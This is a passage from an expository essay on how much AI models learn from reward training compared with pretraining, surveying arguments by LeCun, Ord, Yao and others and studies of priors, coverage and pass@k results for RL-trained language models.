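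or about 17 million to one. These are illustrative upper bounds and not measurements of any real model. The first is too high because most text is partly predictable, so that the next token is seldom a complete surprise.

The second is too high as well. A verdict carries a full bit only if the model succeeds half the time. If it succeeds with probability $p$, the verdict carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

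bits. That is 0.29 bits for a problem the model solves once in twenty attempts and 0.01 bits for one it solves once in a thousand. Reward is therefore least informative where a model has most to learn.

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* counts the 5.3 million attempts in the training of DeepSeek's R1-Zero as 5.3 million bits, or about 660 kilobytes. LoRA is a method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on instead. The company used this kind of count to predict that even a very small add-on would have enough capacity for reinforcement learning. In one experiment, 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts each supplied at most 320,000 bits, while the smallest add-on for an eight-billion-parameter model had three million parameters. That add-on learned as well as the full model. In supervised training, by contrast, small add-ons fell behind once the data exceeded their capacity.

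LeCun's premise therefore looks right for language models. Reward training gives a model very little information, and what the model learns from it takes up very little space.

### Ord's version of the argument

The philosopher Toby Ord updated the argument in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He compares how much information a model gets from the same amount of computation in pretraining and in reinforcement learning. Early in pretraining, a token can supply up to 16 bits. Once the model has learned which tokens are common, a token could supply about 11, and for most of pretraining he estimates about 3.

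An attempt at a hard reasoning problem may take more than 10,000 tokens before the model receives a single bit of information, which is less than 0.0001 bits per token. Ord guesses that an attempt at a software task that takes a person an hour and a half uses about a million tokens. He concludes that reward training on such tasks provides roughly a millionth as much information as pretraining for the same computation. The gap should widen as developers train on longer tasks. He quotes the software developer Steve Newman, who pointed out that an AI learning to manage month-long projects would get one bit a month.

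Much of the information in text might never reach a model's parameters, so Ord checks whether they have room for it. He assumes that GPT-4 has about a trillion parameters, which could hold some 3 × 10¹³ bits, and that it was trained on about ten trillion tokens. That is 3 bits of capacity per token, which matches his estimate of the information each token supplies. The match doesn't prove that the model uses all of this capacity, but it would have to leave nearly all of it unused to close a million-fold gap.

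Ord notes that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, so a higher figure doesn't guarantee more learning. Developers might find ways to give partial credit, although he doubts that a finer score would add more than a few useful bits. He also points out that some information is more useful than other information. A model can nearly always use the knowledge that it failed at its task, but it gains very little from the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board.

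Ord still has to explain why reward training has worked so well. His best guess is that the shortage of information limits a model's breadth but not its depth. DeepMind's Atari agents became superhuman at single games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that nobody specifically had in mind, such as Ming dynasty politics and Harry Potter fan fiction, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 had abilities that surprised the people who released them. Ord expects fewer such surprises from models that improve mainly through reward. He makes a separate argument about cost in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, though Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) describes the data on RL scaling as thin.

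### What a bit is worth

The number of bits a learner receives limits what it can learn but doesn't measure how useful that learning is. A network trained to predict lottery numbers receives about 3.3 bits with every digit and never improves. An engineer who loads a test bridge to its rated weight learns one bit, whether it holds, and may redesign the bridge because of it.

It also doesn't measure how much a learner finds out about acting. Text contains a great deal about what people did, but a reward depends on what this model did, including mistakes that no person would make and no document describes. A few bits can also make a big difference to an agent that already has several ways of behaving, because each bit can halve the number of candidates, so twenty perfectly informative bits would pick out one policy from a million.

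In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) froze a seven-billion-parameter model that scored 76% on a set of school maths problems. They then used reinforcement learning to train an add-on of just 13 numbers, or 26 bytes, which raised the score to 91%. An add-on of 120 numbers raised it to 95%. Add-ons of the same sizes trained to copy worked solutions reached only 83% and 84%.

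The researchers' explanation is that reward separates what matters from what doesn't, because over many attempts only the features that lead to correct answers correlate with it. A model that copies a worked solution can't tell the crucial step from the wording, so it has to store both. The size of the gain is uncertain, because the same untrained model scores 88% on these problems in another of the paper's comparisons. The researchers also mention that this family of models may have seen similar problems in pretraining.

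The result supports both sides. It shows that a very small amount of reward information can have a large effect. But 26 bytes can't hold much mathematics, so nearly all of the skill must already have been in the model.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay by a researcher who had at first agreed with Ord, reaches a similar position. It notes that reward training often produces strong gains within ten steps, which would be practically impossible in pretraining. The essay's explanation is that the bits from pretraining are mostly about predicting the next word, which few people care about in itself, while all of the reward is about success at the task. The essay still agrees with most of LeCun's view, because it holds that reward can move a model only a short way from where it started and can't teach a language from scratch, which would take far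 too many bits.

The essay disagrees with Ord about breadth. According to the essay, neither kind of training generalises very far, and pretraining only seems to because predicting text involves practising a huge variety of tasks at once. If so, developers could get breadth from reward by training on a much wider range of tasks, whereas if Ord is correct, each new task would improve a model at little beyond that task. The two accounts agree about the narrow reward training of 2024 and 2025, so only the results of broader training can decide between them.

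Developers could also give models more than one bit of feedback. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, call the usual reward an "unreasonably uninformative source" and propose adding written criticism, which users and automated judges already produce in large amounts. One of their two methods trains the model to answer as well on the first attempt as it does after reading the criticism. The other also trains it to predict the criticism. This is a practical answer to Ord, but it gets the extra information by adding more prediction, so LeCun could reasonably cite it in support of his view that most learning is prediction.

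The bit count is a strong argument that a system's knowledge has to come mainly from prediction, but it gives only weak support to the claim that reward makes little difference to what the system can do.

### LeCun's quarrel with language models

LeCun has spent years arguing that language models can't lead to human-level intelligence, even though their success after 2020 seemed to support his cake analogy. His position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) sets out a different design. Its main part is a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from the current state and an imagined action. The agent uses it to search for actions whose predicted results best meet its objective. LeCun also argued there that neither bigger language models nor reward would be enough, and that an agent should learn as much as possible by watching, so that it needs few trials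 of its own.

*Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) gives the fullest recent account of LeCun's reasons. He had worked on predicting video for at least ten years, hoping that a system that could do this would come to understand that the world is three-dimensional and that objects move independently. He was surprised when prediction worked so well for text instead. He now explains that a model can give a probability to every possible next word because the vocabulary is limited. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video, and he says that cutting video into word-like pieces doesn't work very well.

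LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network turns the input into a summary that leaves out whatever is unpredictable, and a second network predicts the summary of what comes next. LeCun compares this with the ideal gas law, which predicts the pressure of a gas without tracking individual molecules. The hard part is preventing the first network from producing the same summary for every input, because the second network's predictions would then always be right and the system would learn nothing.

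LeCun also holds that a pure language model writes one token after another and never searches for the best answer. He accepts that some systems generate many candidates and use a second network to choose among them, but he considers this a very primitive kind of search and no longer counts such systems as pure language models. This distinction could make his claim hard to refute, because the leading systems since 2024 add a good deal to the basic language model.

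He has made stronger claims elsewhere. In May 2025 he said that merely scaling up language models would not produce human-level AI, as Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* records, and he was advising researchers not to work on them at all. That December, in The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025), he said the same of adding synthetic data, human trainers and "new tweaks on RL". So his claim includes models with heavy reward training, and their performance is relevant to whether he is right.

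Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports LeCun's objection that almost no AI agents can predict the outcomes of their actions, which he considers a bad and possibly dangerous way to act. This seems too strong for agents that write software, which could hardly get through the hundreds of steps of a long programming task without some idea of what a command will do. They can also run the command and read the result, and on a computer most mistakes are easy to undo. His objection is much stronger for a robot holding a glass, since the glass may break if the robot drops it, and that can't be undone.

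In a speech in Seoul in October 2026, LeCun said that language models do very well at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but that most of the information in the real world is much harder to predict. The Chinese technology site IT之家 covered the speech in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). His evidence was that a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, while no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. The teenager has already spent about seventeen years watching things move, and LeCun thinks machines lack that experience.

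LeCun compared the data in text with the data a child takes in through sight, in an interview described in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). A typical language model trains on about 20 trillion tokens. At three bytes each, 20 to 30 trillion tokens come to a little under 100 terabytes, which is nearly all the text publicly available on the internet. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve delivers about 2 megabytes a second, for a total of 115 terabytes. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never reach human-level AI.

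The comparison is hard to reconcile with his older argument from bits. The model and the child have received about the same amount of data, but the model can write a proof, while the child can find a hidden toy and pour a glass of water. What the data is about evidently matters more than how much of it there is, and Ord's critics make the same point about reward.

Newer evidence may support LeCun's doubts about scale. *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (Cadot, 2026) reports that LeCun and Randall Balestriero posted a study in October claiming that a small, well-fed model forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. But an accurate picture of the world is only one part of LeCun's design, and the study would not by itself show that an agent with such a picture can act well.

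### Agents in the text

Other people who put pretraining first concluded nearly the opposite about language models. They expected a good enough predictor of human text to be able to do much of what humans do, including pursue goals.

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), soon after GPT-3 appeared, that a network trained on enough data would develop ever more sophisticated behaviour because that is the easiest way to keep improving its predictions. It first learns which letters are common, then spelling, then grammar and facts. Once it has learned these, it can improve only on the passages where the next word depends on an argument or on what somebody is trying to do. On this view, nobody has to design reasoning or planning, or reward them separately.

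Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, explained in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) how learning to predict text might lead a model to represent goals. People's beliefs and intentions shape what they write, so a model predicts their words better if it can infer them. He illustrated this with a small artificial collection of texts whose invented authors held different beliefs. A network trained on these texts tended to continue a passage in line with the beliefs of the author who had begun it. Andreas thought real language models did this only imperfectly, and he presented them as building blocks for systems that act on intentions.

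The pseudonymous writer janus took the idea further in *Simulators* (2022), comparing a language model to a physics simulator, which has no goals of its own but can contain things that move. On this account, the characters in the model's text may be agents even though the model is not. A model trained only to predict could in principle simulate an agent with any goal, within the limits of its ability. Suppose a prompt looks like the log of an expert programmer looking for a bug. The most likely continuation is whatever such a programmer would do next, and if somebody connects the model to a real computer, the simulated programmer can fix bugs there.

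The goal belongs to the character whose actions the model predicts, which answers Sutton's objection that next-token prediction isn't a goal. This point does not answer the objection to imitation in "Reward is enough", because the most likely continuation of a log of human actions is something a human would do, mistakes included.

Another difficulty is that internet text, though excellent for learning English and general facts, has too few examples of agents at work, as the July 2026 essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* notes. People tend to publish the finished program and leave out the failed attempts that led to it. Developers now make up for this with "mid-training", an extra round of training on data that resemble the behaviour they want, before they train with rewards. Mid-training may consist of prediction, so it fits the idea that agency can come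 from imitation. But Branwen's argument was about scale, and developers add this stage because ordinary text did not supply enough agency, which supports his critics on that point.

### What to look for

Both kinds of pretraining-first view imply that a system gets most of its knowledge from prediction. An agent that gained comparable knowledge from reward alone would refute this. So far it is the safest of their claims, because prediction provides many more bits of training signal than reward does.

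They also imply that reward remains a small part of training, which could refer to information or to computation. LeCun's figures are about information, and by that measure reward's share could stay tiny indefinitely. Its share of computation could be large, because a model may have to generate a million tokens to get one bit of information from reward. If developers came to spend most of their computers' time on reward training, reward would still be a cherry in LeCun's original sense, but it would be harder to maintain that it was a finishing touch.

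LeCun's third prediction is that learning from reward alone is too slow outside games and simulations. This contradicts the strict reading of "Reward is enough". A single agent that started from random weights and learned broad, useful skills in the real world from reward alone would disprove LeCun's prediction.

Those who expected agency to come from language models make the fourth prediction, that scaling up text prediction produces agency with little reward training. LeCun rejects it. A base model that carried out long tasks with only a good prompt would confirm the prediction. A model that also needed a little training on human preferences would support it less strongly. If the model needs millions of scored attempts at such tasks before it can do them reliably, the prediction fails, even if the model learned each separate skill from text.

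## The case that reward works only on top of a good prior

After 2024, many people who build language models settled on a position between the two camps. They agree with Silver and colleagues that prediction alone doesn't produce a capable agent, and with LeCun that learning from reward alone is too slow. In their view, reward training works well when it starts from a model that already does the right thing some of the time, and for most kinds of task the only known way to get such a model is to pretrain on human data.

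### Agents before language models

OpenAI tried reinforcement learning (RL) before it had good priors. In *The Second Half* (2025), Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at the company, divides RL into an algorithm, an environment and priors, and criticizes the field for spending decades on the algorithm. OpenAI's early plan was to work on environments. It built Gym, a standard set of games for RL agents, and then tried to turn web pages and whole computers into games through projects called World of Bits and Universe. RL did produce strong players of the video game Dota and a dexterous robot hand, but Yao writes that it never came close to solving web navigation, and that agents trained in one domain did not work in another. He thinks they lacked priors, which language pretraining later supplied.

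Andrej Karpathy worked on one of those web agents, which operated pages with a keyboard and mouse. In Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he calls the project "way too early". An agent that presses keys and clicks at random hardly ever gets a reward, so it uses a huge amount of computing power and learns nothing. People who train such agents today start from a language model, and Karpathy thinks they have to.

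These are recollections, and OpenAI never ran a controlled comparison that would settle the question. Its early agents also had much smaller networks and far less computing power than today's agents, so a weak prior may not have been their only problem.

In 2019 Yao built CALM, an agent for text-based games, on top of the language model GPT-2. Even with a prior from pretraining, CALM took millions of RL steps to improve at a single game, and it couldn't transfer what it had learned to a new one. Yao attributes this to such games being too far from ordinary internet text and to CALM's inability to reason before acting.

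### Twenty right choices in a row

A calculation illustrates Karpathy's complaint about rare rewards. Suppose a task takes 20 right choices in a row, each from ten options, and the agent gets a reward only if all 20 are right. An agent that guesses at random succeeds with probability $0.1^{20} = 10^{-20}$. If its prior picks the right option 70% of the time, the probability is $0.7^{20} \approx 0.0008$, or about one success in 1,250 attempts. The last column of this table uses 5.3 million attempts, the number in R1-Zero's training.

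| Chance of each right choice | Chance of all 20 | Attempts per success | Expected successes in 5.3 million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (guessing) | 10⁻²⁰ | 10²⁰ | Practically none |
| 50% | 0.00000095 | About 1 million | 5 |
| 70% | 0.0008 | About 1,250 | About 4,200 |
| 80% | 0.012 | About 87 | About 61,000 |
| 90% | 0.12 | About 8 | About 640,000 |

Reward can strengthen only what the agent sometimes tries, so the guessing agent would learn nothing from R1-Zero's entire training run. The agent with the 70% prior would have thousands of successes to learn from. Even small improvements in the prior matter, since going from 70% to 80% per choice makes success 14 times as frequent.

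The same compounding helps during training, because each success makes the next more likely. Charlie O'Neill, who heads model training at the company Baseten, has described models jumping from a 0.5% to a 90% success rate on a single task during RL. On a task with 20 choices, that would mean going from getting each choice right about 77% of the time to 99.5%. The model would already have been making most of the choices correctly before the jump, even though the jump looks like a new ability from outside.

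Real tasks are easier than the example because they usually have several solutions and an agent can often undo a mistake. More frequent reward can also make up for a poor prior. If the agent got a reward after each right choice and could carry on from there, guessing would take about ten tries per choice, or 200 in all. Self-play in Go provides reward even when the agent plays badly, because one of two equally bad players still wins.

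### Thinking as a kind of action

Yao noticed that people play an unfamiliar game far better than CALM did because they can reason before they act. A player may think that the dungeon is dangerous, so she needs a weapon, and there may be one in a locked chest. Yao treats this reasoning as an extra kind of action that doesn't change the outside world.

Yao says that, under classical RL theory, adding thoughts to an agent's possible actions should make it perform much worse. If one of two boxes contains a million dollars, someone who picks at random wins $500,000 on average. Adding infinitely many empty boxes reduces the expected winnings to zero. Thoughts are like the empty boxes because there are infinitely many of them and none earns a reward by itself. Yao's answer is that pretraining has already exposed the model to similar choices, which gives it some ability to pick the useful ones.

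In terms of the search example, every token of reasoning is another choice the agent can get wrong, so an agent without a prior would do worse with reasoning than without it. A pretrained model writes mostly sensible tokens, and sensible reasoning makes the agent more likely to get the few choices that decide the outcome right. This would explain why reasoning RL arrived only after large language models, though Yao admits he can't fully make sense of it.

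Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's head of research, explains why a pretrained model still needs reward. In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* (2025), he names three components of advanced AI: the transformer (the type of network that language models use), scaled-up pretraining, and reasoning. He doubts that anyone looking back from 2035 will add a fourth. He says pretraining gave models an intuitive sense of the answer, but some problems, such as multiplying two five-digit numbers, require working through steps on a scratch pad. Because people rarely publish the thoughts that led to their answers, a model has to learn for itself which thoughts help.

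McGrew also gives an example from robotics. OpenAI spent years teaching a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube. Physical Intelligence, which builds on existing language and vision models, can get robots to fold laundry, handle cardboard and pack eggs in months. The example is good evidence for the value of a prior, but McGrew doesn't say how much reward training Physical Intelligence's robots received.

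Yao and McGrew differ in emphasis. Yao suspects that the RL algorithm is "the most trivial part" once the right prior and reasoning are available. McGrew thought in 2025 that pretraining had reached diminishing returns and that the quick gains were in reasoning. There may be no general answer to whether the prior or the algorithm matters more, since reward training needs both occasional successes and an algorithm that learns from them.

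### Where the prior comes from

O'Neill gave his figures in a discussion that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, also took part. According to the transcript that 张 published in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, Schulman recalled that people at OpenAI at first doubted that predicting text could lead to intelligence. They expected noise to drown out the parts that matter, because those parts make up such a small share of the prediction loss. They thought they would have to design a better objective, but plain prediction worked.

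Schulman says the biggest advances were kinds of generalisation that nobody had good reason to expect. He gives one example from pretraining, where predicting text generalised to tasks that need real understanding of the input, and one from reward training, where training on checkable tasks generalised to tasks that are harder to check. He doesn't argue that either stage matters more.

Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, thinks the prior contributes more. In 张's summary, he says that mid-training on large amounts of synthetic reasoning takes a model about 80% of the way to its final state after RL. But Schulman mentions that many open models learn from the outputs of Claude, Anthropic's model, which has itself been trained with RL. A prior built on synthetic reasoning from such a model includes the results of that earlier RL, so its success is weak evidence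 for what a model can learn from predicting human text alone.

Karpathy calls pretraining a "crappy" version of evolution that is practical with today's technology. It gives RL a starting point, much as evolution gives a newborn gazelle the ability to run. Patel objected that three gigabytes of DNA can't specify every connection in a brain, so evolution must pass on a way of learning more than knowledge. Karpathy replied that a pretrained model acquires both facts and general procedures, such as learning a new pattern from examples in the prompt. He suspects that the facts partly hinder the model, and would like to remove many of them while keeping the procedures. If he is right, a good prior could contain far fewer facts than today's models do.

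### What it means for a prior to cover a task

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, give a formal version of the idea that a model must sometimes succeed. Let $\pi(y \mid x)$ be the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$ in the training data, and $\hat\pi(y \mid x)$ the probability that the trained model gives it. For a prompt picked at random and a response drawn from the data, the coverage profile is

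$$\text{Cov}_N(\hat\pi) = \Pr\big[\,\pi(y \mid x) \ge N \cdot \hat\pi(y \mid x)\,\big].$$

This is the share of responses in the data that are at least $N$ times more common there than in the model's output, so a low value means good coverage. Suppose a proof makes up 10% of the data's responses to a prompt and 0.01% of the model's. The ratio is 1,000, so the model misses the proof at $N = 100$ but covers it at $N = 10{,}000$.

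The number $N$ corresponds to a budget of attempts. Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling, which draws $N$ responses and keeps the best one. Their main theorem says that next-token training produces good coverage without aiming for it. If training picks the model with the highest likelihood on $n$ examples from a set of possible models $\Pi$, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$, for any $N \ge 8$,

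$$\text{Cov}_N(\hat\pi) \lesssim \frac{1}{\log N}\,\inf_{\varepsilon > 0}\left\{\frac{\log \mathcal{N}_\infty(\Pi, \varepsilon)}{n} + \varepsilon\right\} + \frac{\log \mathcal{N}_\infty(\Pi, c\log N) + \log(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $\mathcal{N}_\infty(\Pi, \alpha)$ is the number of models needed to approximate every model in $\Pi$ to within $\alpha$ in log-probability, $c$ is a constant, and $\lesssim$ means the inequality holds up to constant factors. Coverage improves with more examples and with a larger budget of attempts. The length of the response does not appear directly in the bound.

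That absence is surprising because a model's errors add up over a long response, and a bound based on the total error predicts that the number of attempts must grow exponentially with length, much as in the example of the 20 choices. The theorem gives a reason why a model can still find long solutions in a feasible number of attempts.

The theorem assumes that some model in $\Pi$ matches the data exactly, that training finds the most likely model, and that the prompts come from the same distribution in both stages. Its most restrictive assumption is that the data already contain good responses to the task at a reasonable rate. The theorem therefore doesn't explain how a model could prove something that nobody had proved before. Chen and colleagues also say that the minimal conditions for RL, as opposed to best-of-N, are unknown.

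Lower prediction loss does not always mean better coverage, because the loss is an average and coverage depends on the worst misses. Suppose there are 100 problems with one right answer each. Model A gives every right answer a probability of 25%, for an average loss of 2 bits. Model B gives the right answer 95% on 90 problems and 0.01% on the other ten, for an average loss of about 1.4 bits. B predicts better and solves far more problems with a single attempt, but with 16 attempts per problem, A solves about 99% of them and B about 90%. Reward training could therefore improve A on all 100 problems, while on ten of them B would produce almost no right answers to reinforce.

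Chen and colleagues saw something similar when they trained small models on a graph problem. The models kept getting closer to the data on average, but their coverage sometimes got worse. For large $N$, coverage was the better predictor of success.

### How good the prior has to be

If this view is right, the same reward training should help a strong base model more than a weak one, and fail on one that is weak enough. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with chess in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They pretrained small models on human games, trained them on examples of written-out reasoning, and then used RL on puzzles, rewarding only completely correct solutions. Because they controlled both pretraining and RL, they could start the same RL from checkpoints with different amounts of pretraining.

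Models with a lower pretraining loss did better after RL, with a rank correlation between 0.93 and 0.99 depending on the amount of RL. Models that had seen more games also improved faster during RL. The team found the same pattern in a language model with a billion parameters, pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text and then trained with RL on maths problems. Pretraining loss was evidently a good guide to performance after RL here, although Chen and colleagues show that it can be misleading.

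RL from weakly pretrained chess models gave limited gains, as the view predicts. But as total compute grew, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. Once the prior was good enough, a larger share of any added compute was best used for RL. This fits the claim that a good prior must come first better than it fits Yao's claim that priors matter most.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, found a sharper threshold. They gave small models arithmetic word problems with the same underlying logic in two settings, such as a zoo and a school. In pretraining, the models saw problems of up to 20 steps in the first setting but only two-step problems, the simplest kind, in the second. RL then covered both settings at all lengths. RL failed to carry the skill over to the second setting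 when that setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, but succeeded at 1%, even on 20-step problems.

The 1% figure comes from one artificial task and is weak evidence about commercial models. It does show that researchers can measure how good a prior has to be, and that it may not have to be very good. Once the model had learned to solve long problems elsewhere, it needed only a little practice with easy problems before it could learn the rest from reward.

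Without such measurements, the view's defenders can explain almost any RL result by calling the prior good enough or too weak afterwards. Yao, for example, judged GPT-2's prior inadequate only after the CALM agent had failed to generalise. To test the view fairly, researchers would fix the training tasks, the reward and the number of attempts, measure how often the base model succeeds before RL, and predict from that where RL will fail. Whether RL can reach solutions that the base model practically never produced is a separate dispute.

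AlphaZero learned Go from random play, so it is not literally true that reward works only on top of a good prior. The claim can hold only for broad, open-ended tasks where random behaviour almost never earns a reward. Even this narrower claim would be false if an agent that started from random weights and was rewarded only for results learned to do many kinds of long computer tasks with a practical amount of experience. It would also be false if, in a series of experiments like the chess one, weakly and strongly pretrained models ended up equally capable after the same RL.

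## Does reward training create abilities or select existing ones?

"Reward is enough" predicts that interaction takes an agent past the limits of recorded data. For language models, the prediction fails if reward training only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do. R1-Zero, which DeepSeek described in *Nature* in September 2025, became the standard example in this dispute because its reward training used no worked human solutions.

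### Where R1-Zero started

*DeepSeek-R1* says the team trained R1-Zero without worked solutions because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model tried. RL raised its average accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 15.6% to 77.9%, and taking its most common answer over 16 attempts brought the score to 86.7%, well above the average human competitor. The model's reasoning also changed in ways the reward did not require. It grew longer, and the model increasingly checked its own steps and tried other approaches. At one stage the model suddenly began to write "wait" much more often when it went back over its work.

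DeepSeek started from a model that already had a strong prior. DeepSeek-V3-Base has 671 billion parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, including a lot of mathematics and code. DeepSeek used ordinary web pages and e-books, but acknowledges in an appendix that these contained a significant amount of worked reasoning and that some pages held answers written by OpenAI's models. According to the appendix, training on this data let the base model generate plausible solutions, and RL could then pick out and improve the good ones.

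So only the second stage used no human solutions. A starting score of 15.6% also means about one attempt in six was correct before RL began. The higher average doesn't show whether the model learned to solve more problems or only became more reliable on the same ones, so researchers compare pass@k before and after training.

### Base models catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reward training on mathematics, programming and problems with images. With one attempt per problem, the reward-trained models did better than the models they had started from. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the starting models overtook them. On one set of maths problems, a model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the set before reward training than after it, given 128 attempts at each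 problem.

The team followed one model, Qwen2.5-7B, through training on 2,000 competition problems:

| Training steps | Practised problems: pass@1 | Practised problems: pass@256 | New problems: pass@1 | New problems: pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

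After step 150, pass@1 rose by another 16 points on the problems the model had practised but by only 3 on new ones. Pass@256 fell slightly on both.

Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved one that its starting model never had, but failed on four that the starting model had solved. Yue and colleagues tried six RL algorithms, and none clearly extended the range of problems the model could solve. Making the trained model's output more random didn't restore the range it had lost.

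Yue and colleagues also measured how probable the trained model's answers were under the base model. Per token, these answers were about as probable as the base model's most typical ones. They take this as evidence that RL had added no new lines of reasoning. However, the test covered only two problems, and an average over a whole answer can hide a few very unlikely tokens, which may be the ones that matter.

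The range did grow when a small model learned to copy the answers of a stronger one, a method called distillation. Yue and colleagues think the prior makes RL's first successes possible but also keeps nearly everything the model tries close to what it already does. They suggest that better exploration or many rounds of interaction might overcome this, and they don't regard it as a limit on RL in general. In their experiments, the model submitted one answer and received one verdict, which is far less interaction than Silver and colleagues had in mind.

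Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, examined 29 school maths problems that a small model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. Here, "wrong" means that the model failed when it always chose the most probable token. When the model from before RL sampled its answers instead, it solved all 29 problems within 64 attempts and was right 23.5% of the time. The result therefore provides little evidence about problems that a model hardly ever solves.

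Du and colleagues also examined a similar model with a tool that breaks its internal activity into features people can interpret. A short period of RL had mainly strengthened features for layout, such as breaks between steps and the markers around an answer. Adding these features to the version of the model without RL training reproduced around 80% of the gain. Much of the early improvement came from putting answers where the grader could find them. But after another 2,000 training steps, the share of correct answers rose from 30% to 41% even when the team ignored layout, so longer training did add some reasoning.

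### Borrowing one token in 25

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried to find where in an answer RL helps. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then generated answers with a hybrid of the base and trained models. When both models had the same top choice for the next token, the hybrid sampled from the base model's probabilities. Their top choices differed at about 4% of positions, and there the hybrid used the trained model's top choice.

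| How the answer was written | Accuracy | Share of the RL gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% | – |
| Base model, with "Alright" as its first word | 13.2% | 35% |
| The same, with the base model's own top choice wherever the two disagree | 14.7% | 51% |
| Hybrid, with the trained model's choice wherever the two disagree | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Trained model alone | 19.3% | 100% |

Someone who thinks RL selects existing abilities can point out that the base model wrote 96% of the hybrid's text. The result for "Alright" supports that view even more strongly, because a single word can't contain any mathematics. The trained model usually begins "Alright, I have this problem", and Zhang and colleagues cite work that links this opening to Qwen3's training data. The word probably triggers a style of careful reasoning that the base model had already learned.

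But 4% of an answer that averages about 6,200 tokens is around 250 tokens, and the hybrid needs the trained model to choose all of them. A club player would win many more games if a grandmaster overruled one in 25 of his moves, but this would not show that he could already play like a grandmaster.

Zhang and colleagues also found no simple rule that could reproduce the trained model's choices. The trained model writes "Wait" 5.7 times per answer and the base model 0.3 times, but when they made the base model write it at fixed kinds of places, accuracy fell to 4.5%. Most of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording. RL seems to have taught the model which choice to make at particular points.

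As in Yue and colleagues' experiments, the trained model no longer led the base model at 256 attempts, solving 61.4% of the problems compared with the base model's 61.6%. The hybrid solved 67.5%, a statistically significant lead over the trained model but not over the base model. A trained model's own pass@k can therefore understate what it has learned, because its choices help solve more problems when they are combined with the base model's variety. Zhang and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove RL created any solution the base model could not have produced. The hybrid also uses more computation for the same number of attempts, since it runs two models at once.

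### What pass@k can show

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

Suppose $p$ is one in a million. The chance of finding the solution in 1,024 attempts is about 0.1%, and a 95% chance takes about three million attempts. The solution is "present" in the model only in the sense that a language model gives almost every possible text some probability, which is of no practical use to someone who needs the answer. Yue and colleagues accept that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution, so they consider only numbers of attempts that someone might realistically make.

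Repeated failure also doesn't prove that a model can never succeed, because no experiment can distinguish a probability of zero from a very small one. If a model fails 1,024 times in a row, its success rate could still be as high as 0.3%, since a model with that rate would have about a 5% chance of failing every time.

Guessing causes errors in the other direction. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would solve about 23% of the problems within 256 attempts and 64% within 1,024. To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's rare correct answers on the hardest AIME problems. They found an attempt with valid reasoning for at least five of the seven problems. They also saw the same pattern in programming, where passing all the tests by luck is nearly impossible. So the base models do catch up,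 but the exact height of an AIME curve at a large $k$ doesn't mean much.

The small size of these experiments also matters. These models have between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, while R1-Zero has 671 billion. The run in Yue and colleagues' table took 450 steps, each with eight attempts at each of 128 questions, for a total of about 460,000 attempts. R1-Zero made 5.3 million, and newer commercial models have probably made far more. Yue and colleagues leave open whether longer training would eventually take a model beyond what its base model can do.

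### Learning to combine skills

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) invented a task whose solutions a model could not have seen in pretraining. They made up functions that change a string of letters, for example by reversing or repeating it, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. The model first learned each function separately while it could see the definition. They then hid the definitions and asked the model for the result of applying one function to the output of another.

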